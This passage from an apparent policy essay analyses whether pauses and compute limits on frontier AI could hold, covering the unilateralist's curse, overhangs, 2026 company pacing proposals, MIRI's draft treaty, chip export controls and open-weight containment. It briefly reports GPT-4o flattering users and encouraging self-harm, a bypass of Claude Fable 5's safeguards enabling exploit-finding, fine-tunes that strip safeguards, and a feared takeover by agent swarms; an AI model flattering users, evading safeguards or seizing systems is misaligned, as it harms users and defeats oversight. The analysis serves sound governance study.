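A pause fails as soon as one capable developer decides against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who can each take a step that affects all the others. Even if everyone cares only about the common good, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because each person judges separately and only one has to be too optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

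Suppose that training a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of n developers has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them trains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula gives an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. When p is 5%, the chance that at least one developer misjudges is about 23% for 5 developers and 64% for 20. No developer here is reckless, since each judges correctly 95% of the time.

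Real developers do not decide independently. Suppose they all rely on the same safety test, which wrongly clears the model 10% of the time, and each has a 50% chance of acting on a wrong clearance. Each developer still has a 5% chance of making the mistake, but the chance that at least one makes it is now about 10%, whether there are 5 developers or 20. The drawback is that when the test fails, about ten of the twenty will train the model at once.

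Rivalry can raise p, because a developer who fears that a competitor is about to go ahead may become more willing to do the same. If p rises to 15%, the probability that at least one of five developers goes ahead rises to 56%. A developer who learns that nineteen others saw the same evidence and refused, however, has good reason to doubt its own optimism. If such deference lowered p to 1%, the probability for twenty developers would fall to 18%. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, suggests that members of a group decide together, deliberate before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to one another.

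A pause also has to last. If five developers reconsider every quarter, with p at 5% each time, there is an 87% chance that at least one goes ahead within two years. On average, the first does so after 4.4quarters, or about 13 months. Such a pause will probably fail, but probably only after gaining a good deal of time.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole approach. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity, which asks people to hold back when the rest of the group disagrees. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker when the action is publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A developer who waits can still publish later, while nobody can undo a release if the developer misjudged the danger.

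Bostrom and colleagues assume good motives, but companies also want revenue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whether or not its rivals slow down, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. Even proof that its rivals had stopped would not persuade a company to stop, because it would gain the most by continuing alone. The problem is easier if executives mean it when they say they would slow down if others did. Trustworthy evidence that the others had done so could then be enough to persuade them.

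### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Even if every leading developer keeps to the pause, it might also create an overhang, where improvements that would have come gradually arrive all at once when the pause ends. Chips would keep getting cheaper, and researchers elsewhere would keep finding better methods. At the rates Pilz and colleagues cite, the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year. After a two-year pause, a developer could train, for the same money, a model that would have cost about 13 times as much at the start.

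In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center was then testing models for dangerous abilities, made a version of this argument about agents. He wanted researchers to share what they knew about the abilities and limits of agents built on language models, even though this might attract investment. If agents were weak only because few people had worked on them, he argued, easy improvements remained to be made. Once there was more money to be made, investment would rise quickly and people would make those improvements in a rush. More work on agents in 2023 would therefore mean slower progress later. Christiano saw the same danger in refusing to train models on human feedback, because people would underestimate what the models could do and the eventual change would be more abrupt.

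The history of AI agents fits only part of this. Better scaffolds alone did not make AutoGPT and its successors work well, so there was evidently little unused potential that scaffolding could bring out. But Z.ai's work on GLM-5.2 showed that further training can bring out a lot of unused potential in a finished model, if someone has the right training tasks.

Christiano's proposal also combines building better agents with testing them and publishing how capable they are. A laboratory can do the testing and publishing without building better agents. This would reduce surprise, though the published results might still attract some investment.

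A simple calculation helps show the effects and limits of an overhang. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as it has recently. Suppose also that all developers stop for a year, then advance at three times the usual speed until they reach the level they would have reached without the pause.

| Points above the starting level | Reached without a pause | Reached with a pause | Delay |
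|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months |
| 14 | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months |
| 21 | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |

No level arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. An earlier arrival would require the pause to draw in money or developers that would otherwise have stayed out. But people have less time between levels, because the climb from 7 points to 21 takes 4 months instead of 12. Such a pause helps if the danger lies at one particular level and defenders can prepare for it in advance, but it may do harm if they can prepare only by watching each model in use before the next one arrives.

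The table also favours the objection by assuming that developers would catch up completely, which they probably would not. Large training runs take weeks or months, data centres take longer to build, and a team learns from each run how to do the next. Christiano conceded that progress depends partly on the passage of time, not only on investment.

The case for accepting some overhang depends on what people do with the delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. Amodei expects that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the best time to pause is shortly before models become dangerous, but that is also when the next model is worth the most money.

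The two main objections to a pause are that other developers would carry on, and that cheaper chips and better methods would accumulate unused, creating an overhang. These objections weaken each other, because developers who carried on would use the chips and methods as they appeared. A large overhang would accumulate only if nearly all developers had paused.

### How far would the followers slow down?

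Suppose the leaders stop for a year but the followers, who are four months behind, do not. Four months is within the range of lags that various groups measured in 2026. How long this delays a more powerful model depends on whether the followers keep up the leaders' usual pace.

| Followers' pace, compared with the leaders' usual pace | Followers draw level after | Delay to the frontier by the end of the year |
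|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 months | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months | 10 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 12 months |

In the first row, the followers catch up with the leaders in month 4 and then advance for eight more months, so the frontier ends the year four months behind where it would have been without the pause. In the last row, nobody passes the leaders during the pause.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on which developers join. If Anthropic had stopped alone in April 2026, OpenAI would have taken its place within weeks or months. Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's own view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

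If all the leading closed developers stopped, there are two reasons to expect an outcome closer to the second row. Followers would have no new models to distil from, though nobody knows how much that would slow them. Leaders also have unpublished knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic, at least, believes that its rivals lack useful knowledge. A company may overvalue its secrets, and it has commercial reasons to keep them, but followers would need time to rediscover any useful knowledge those secrets contain.

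Leaders may also be pulling away for the reason Amodei gives. If the best internal models now speed up research, the developer with the best model speeds up the most. Followers who took over the lead would start with weaker models and so advance more slowly than the leaders would have.

Few organisations can afford to go beyond the frontier. Liu reports, from accounts that investors gave to the press, that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so its operating costs were about $19 billion in three months. Much of that went on serving customers, and a follower can match an older model for far less. But a pause limited to the very largest training runs would need the agreement of perhaps five developers rather than twenty, and the formula for the unilateralist's curse gives it a much better chance of holding.

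The closest followers do not lag by a fixed amount in every ability, which weakens this case. GLM-5.3 quickly narrowed the wide gap that Kimi K3 had left in exploit-building. Followers who already have a strong base model and know how to train it could keep producing dangerous abilities for some time without anything new to copy.

### June 2026: two Anthropic models off the market

An American government order created a brief, unplanned test of what happens when a leading developer's newest models become unavailable. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after Anthropic had unveiled them. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find, and potentially exploit, software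 flaws. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone. On 30 June, it made Fable 5 widely available again and began restoring Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved American organisations.

Rivals kept developing models in the meantime. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and by 23 June OpenAI had an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber that outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI at first offered its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. But according to AP, it did so at the administration's request, so it was hardly following another company's example.

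Eighteen days is too short to train a leading model, so Anthropic's rivals must have begun this work before the order. The episode therefore does not show how competitors would respond to a long pause. The order also stopped people from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from training others. The episode does confirm that a developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users at once, and that doing so does not affect other developers' models.

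### What the companies proposed

In July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in SmarterX, *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a means of slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not ask anyone to stop yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for starting early because, without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to cooperate when they need to, or will have to do it by much worse means.

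OpenAI's pause followed in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, so such caution costs money even after training resumes.

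Outsiders had to take the company's word for why it had paused. Liu reports that some people online suspected a marketing exercise, or wondered whether laboratories would start to explain failed training runs as safety measures. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. At about the same time, OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because Astra was using so much computing power. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is being careful or is short of chips.

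Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, tries to deal with this. Its plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

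Anthropic committed only to the first step and did not promise to slow down unilaterally. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting training. Leaders of some of the other largest AI companies backed the call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Downes doubts that the measures match the danger Amodei describes, a swarm of agents that could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That doubt is reasonable about the first step, because evaluators can report a dangerous training run but have no power to stop it. METR's experience suggests that they may also be unable to publish most of what they find.

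In November Amodei followed the essay with a plan for legislation. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's September essay gives the charge some support, since he promises in it that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement to slow down together tends to benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead. But a company can gain from a rule that is also needed, and Sacks's charge concerns the proposers' motives, not whether followers would catch up or what defenders could do with the time.

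The latest proposals concern where to set the limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits in November, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If the probability rises to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls from 2.30 to 2.08 in this example. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would not let its models' loss fall below a certain level until it could understand and monitor them well enough.

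In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that companies must follow shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost".

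Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and in return published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely do. But he argued that loss, which describes a model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using loss as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

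GLM-5.3 supports Kaplan's point. If Z.ai did reuse GLM-5.2's base, the two models have the same pre-training loss, even though GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits. A limit based on loss alone would not have detected that improvement. It also would not have covered the reinforcement learning that OpenAI chose to pause in August. Pachocki, however, proposed using loss together with other measurements, and the value of the limits may depend largely on what those measurements are.

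The exchange is also modest evidence that one company's openness can prompt another to be open, since Kaplan published Anthropic's figures because Pachocki had published OpenAI's. Z.ai's short delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights closely resembled Project Glasswing and may be a similar case. Neither company gave up a model it wanted to build. To do that, they would need to know much more than they can learn from the November proposal. Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

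## Could an enforced limit on AI development hold?

A law or treaty can bind developers who would never join a voluntary pause. To enforce such a law or treaty, governments need something they can find, count and withhold, which in most proposals is the chips that developers use for training. A limit on those chips could probably prevent the largest training runs for some years. But governments would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the same capability out of reach, and it would do little about model weights that are already public.

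### Why governments would control chips

Developers make models from data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it has four useful properties.

| Property | Why computing power has it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Frontier training needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023 | A state could build underground, and finding a building does not reveal what its chips are doing |
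| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Users can rent chips from abroad |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed | The count does not show how efficiently a developer uses them |
| Concentrated supply | One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia designs over 90% of the AI chips in data centres | Other suppliers may emerge |

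Data and algorithms lack most of these properties because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Finished models are also hard to police, since running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments must regulate the development of AI as well as its use.

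Control over chips lets a government influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". The government could slow the whole field, favour some developers over others, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. All of these affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, even if it eventually reaches everyone.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

Suppose a law bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because a model that takes that much computing would be dangerous. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then after four years the same model needs only

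10²⁶ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

At $2 per chip-hour, and with the same assumptions as the GLM-5 estimate, the cost falls from about $140 million to $1.7 million. Developers no longer need the large run that the law still bans.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The rate is the best-supported figure here for language models, but it may now be too low. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek made more than half of the frontier's usual gain without using more training compute. If that was typical, better methods were contributing more to progress than extra compute. Epoch AI had estimated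 in 2024 that the compute behind frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so better methods would have been worth at least a four- to fivefold yearly increase in compute. This is a rough inference from one company, which could also learn from the leaders' models.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Operations needed after four years | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
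| 2.5 times | Image recognition up to 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 |
| 3 times | Language models, 2024 study | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 5 times | Inference from DeepSeek in 2025 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 |

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to the same 2024 study. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and regulators might get little warning of the next such invention.

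A threshold for training runs also does not cover improvements that need little training, or none, as with scaffolds. Post-training enhancements in 2023 typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so somebody could add one to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while using fewer than 10²⁴.

Reinforcement learning is easier than pre-training to spread over many sites, because the machines that attempt the tasks don't need to be near the ones that update the weights. A hundred buildings with 16 chips each could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week if every chip ran at the full rated speed of an Nvidia H100. The work would take longer in practice, but an inspector looking for one large data centre would miss these sites.

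### MIRI's draft treaty

Proposals for an international compute limit go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues have written a much more detailed version. They aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

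The draft sets three limits. The table also shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at full rated speed, because 16 is the largest group of chips anyone could keep outside a monitored facility.

| Type of training | Operations | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | About a week |
| Further training of a finished model | 10²³ | Banned | About ten weeks |
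| Training a new model | 10²⁴ | Banned | About two years |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. Their treaty's limits are strict enough that, on the estimates given earlier, GLM-5 and DeepSeek's 2025 models would all have been illegal. The treaty would therefore stop trailing developers as well as leading ones.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them. Any training above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see the code and data. Intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers would help find undeclared chips.

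To keep its thresholds effective for longer, the treaty also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues expect this to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, because few have the necessary skills. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing them. This restriction is the most unusual part of the draft and probably the hardest to enforce, because people can come up with a better method without a data centre and may be able to share it in a short message.

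The draft would let people go on using weights that are already public, and would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP only to prevent large improvements to them. An enhancement of the size typical in 2023, one per cent of pre-training compute, would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP for GLM-5 by current estimates, so it would be legal if the inspectors approved it. Running such a model would need no approval, because GLM-5.3 fits on about ten H100s, fewer than the 16 that a person could keep at home or in an office.

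Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference too, which would require "more invasive measures". They wrote in 2025, hoping to stop development before such a model existed. If an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability appears in early 2027, the treaty could not remove it, but could still prevent the much stronger models it is mainly meant to stop.

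The treaty would also have to include China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was willing to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. The two countries have since taken a small step of this kind, an incident-reporting hotline that the White House announced in September 2026.

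### Amodei's outline for American law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, and proposes that American law slow it down instead. His outline limits how companies develop and use frontier models, without relying on a fixed amount of compute. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its main provisions:

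- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
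- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period needs evaluators, because counting chips would not reveal whether researchers were using a new model too early. The evaluators would also need enough power and staff to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises another American proposal, under which the government's CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model untested if CAISI missed its deadline. Amodei's version includes the power to block, but an understaffed agency might seldom be ready to use it.

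The law would also have to define when a model is too dangerous. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would have allowed models to be blocked only above a threshold that some recent laws also use: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amodei's November phrase, "an unacceptable risk to the public", leaves more to the agency's judgement.

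In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how much time the waiting period would gain. According to Lifland, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If it applied to every improvement from January 2027, Lifland's model predicts that AI research would be fully automated about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show how a wait of up to three months for each model can delay a milestone by less than three months, since people and older models continue the research in the meantime.

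Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version and postponed pre-training its next models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, because a six-week delay can take away much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the field.

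Amodei would respond to Chinese competition by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely, protecting weights and secret methods, and cracking down on distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies three bills he supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These measures could slow the spread of future models, but they would not recall GLM-5.3 or stop somebody abroad from training it further.

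Lifland doubts that domestic law can gain enough time to make very advanced AI safe. Lifland expects that work to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, a law like Amodei's needs either an international agreement or export controls that keep Chinese developers much further behind than they are now.

### How existing controls perform

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies get restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use them remotely.

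The best-known case of alleged chip smuggling is unresolved. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, after some attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating.

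Senators pressed the question of how many chips have reached China (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Without a reliable count, nobody can tell whether smuggling is a minor or a main source of China's supply. The government also depends partly on Nvidia to notice suspicious buyers, although Nvidia profits from selling to them. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this point more harshly at the hearing, accusing Huang of putting national security at risk to boost profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

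If the limit on training compute is low, a small number of smuggled chips can be enough to exceed it. Under the earlier assumptions, about 2,200 chips could repeat GLM-5's pre-training in three months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips in the same time, and a smuggler would find it much harder to acquire and hide that many. Controls that work well against the largest runs may therefore fail once better methods make smaller runs dangerous.

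Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier in 2026 despite the export rules. With unlimited chips they might have been even closer, or ahead, so the rules may still have had some effect. DeepSeek's models used far less compute than the American models they matched, which suggests that a chip shortage limits capability less than it limits compute.

The European Union regulates the models instead of the chips. Under its AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or end their availability on the European market, and fine their developers.

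GLM-5 shows the weakness of the EU's compute threshold. Its estimated pre-training compute, 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, is below the threshold, and later versions built on a similar base could be too, unless further training added a lot of compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, but withdrawing an open-weight model from the market does not delete the copies people have downloaded. The Commission has held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how well they work against a developer that resists.

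### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who doubt that governments can control AI often argue that software is harder to control than uranium, and this is true of finished models. Producing another kilogram of enriched uranium takes a large industrial plant, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours, and each copy works as well as the original. A stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material, whereas somebody who downloads GLM-5.3 needs only ordinary AI chips to run it.

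The amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a simple bomb depends mostly on physics, so inspectors can use much the same thresholds for decades, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Chips also have many more legitimate uses than weapons-grade uranium, so an inspector who finds a thousand of them still has to learn what they are being used for.

Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium. Both need scarce equipment from a few suppliers, large sites and a lot of electricity, and both take long enough for others to notice. A country that knows how to train such a model still cannot do so without the chips. The comparison therefore supports controls on training new models, though it doesn't help with models that have already been released.

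Nuclear agreements also provide models for the rules of an AI treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that countries can agree to limits and inspections, but add that precedent does not prove an AI treaty would work.

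The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept some countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired them anyway, as did North Korea, which had signed and then left. A similar record for AI would be a failure by the standard of Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. It would be a considerable success for someone mainly worried about hackers, because a few states with a dangerous model are a smaller threat than thousands of criminals with it, provided the states keep the weights secret.

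### Who would hold the power

An authority that can stop dangerous training can also use its power to favour its friends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model. Lifland expects disputed judgements even with such a procedure, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

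MIRI's treaty would concentrate power further. American and Chinese officials could decide what everyone else may train, and governments would track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse this. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company may build a superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That reply is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting a great deal of surveillance to prevent something they consider unlikely.

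Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards that could make any such system less intrusive. Governments would leave small-scale computing alone, monitor in ways that protect privacy, restrict compute only where waiting to act until after harm occurs would be unacceptable, and review the controls regularly.

Falling compute requirements make the first safeguard hard to maintain. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They do not want governments to monitor those computers, and instead propose restricting research that reduces the compute needed for training. A government that rejected both measures could still enforce a limit, but only for several years.

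## What can be contained once weights are public?

Limits on training do not affect a model that people have already downloaded. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can stop the model from spreading, although some would-be attackers will still lack the hardware or materials they need. This hinders hackers much less than people trying to make biological weapons. Most useful precautions therefore have to come before release, or in the months before an open-weight model catches up with a closed one.

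### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's machines.

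The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it can't spot misuse and close an account. Researchers struggle to track how widely an open-weight model has spread, because people alter it and pass it on, often across borders. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Hardware

Running a large model requires a machine with enough memory to hold it. vLLM is free software for running models on servers, and its guide to *GLM-5.3* recommends eight H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The model's roughly 750 billion weights take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves about 380 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. A more compressed version takes up about 465 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs at least eight of the newer GB300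 chips, according to vLLM's guide *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8 H200s | $37 | $27,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 GB300s | About $75 | About $54,000 |

These figures use the November 2026 median prices in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and count a GB300 at the price of the closely related B300. Prices vary a lot between providers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists eight H200s at $47.76 an hour in most regions, while the cheapest provider in Sarı's index charges less than half the median.

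An attacker may need the machine for only two days. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build each exploit, and renting eight H200s for that long costs about $1,800. Needing this hardware stops a person with only a gaming computer, unless they can accept a very slow version that reads the weights from disk, but it doesn't stop a state or a criminal group that expects to extort far more than the rental costs.

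The hardware barrier is weakening mainly because smaller models are improving, not because chips are getting cheaper. By Sarı's count, the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of listings changed over that time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Hardware may therefore delay an individual attacker by about two years.

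### Hosting companies

People who cannot buy such a server can rent one, or pay a company that already runs the model. A company that runs the model can read its customers' requests and refuse some of them. A company that only rents out chips usually knows who is paying but not what they ask the model to do.

Even a host that reads every request would find misuse hard to recognise. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. A security company might order the same work, so a host would have to check who its customers are, as banks do.

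Attackers can also try one provider after another. Sarı's index covers 75 providers. If each of them independently turned away 95% of malicious customers, an attacker who tried them all would have a 98% chance of finding one that accepted. Shared blacklists would make this harder, but a provider in another country might ignore them.

A developer can set some conditions for hosts through its licence. According to the cloud company Thunder Compute, Kimi K3's licence requires companies with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot, if they sell access to the model. That is a commercial term, but a developer could use a similar one to require hosts to check their customers. It would bind large, law-abiding hosts but not anyone running a private copy. Screening by hosts mostly stops careless or casual misusers, though payment records may also help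 investigators after an attack.

### Physical materials and the police

An attacker who wants to make a pathogen needs materials as well as advice. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it. They can still do this however many people have the model, because they decide on each order separately.

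Screening works best against a novice with no access to a laboratory. A trained scientist may already have materials or trusted suppliers, and a state can make its own materials. Screening also fails if the buyer finds a company that does not screen, or a way around the checks. SecureBio's experts doubted GPT-6 Astra's best answer on getting past screening, but a later model may do better. Hacking has no comparable checkpoint, since the attacker needs only a computer and a target.

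The police can still act against people who misuse a model, but they can seldom act earlier, because having the weights is generally legal. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to discourage an attack: making it harder and making punishment more likely. The threat of punishment works on people who fear prison and live where the police can reach them, but it does little against hackers protected by a foreign government or terrorists who expect to die. AI may also make investigation harder if it lets plotters use fewer accomplices, because fewer people could then reveal the plot.

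### What developers must do before release

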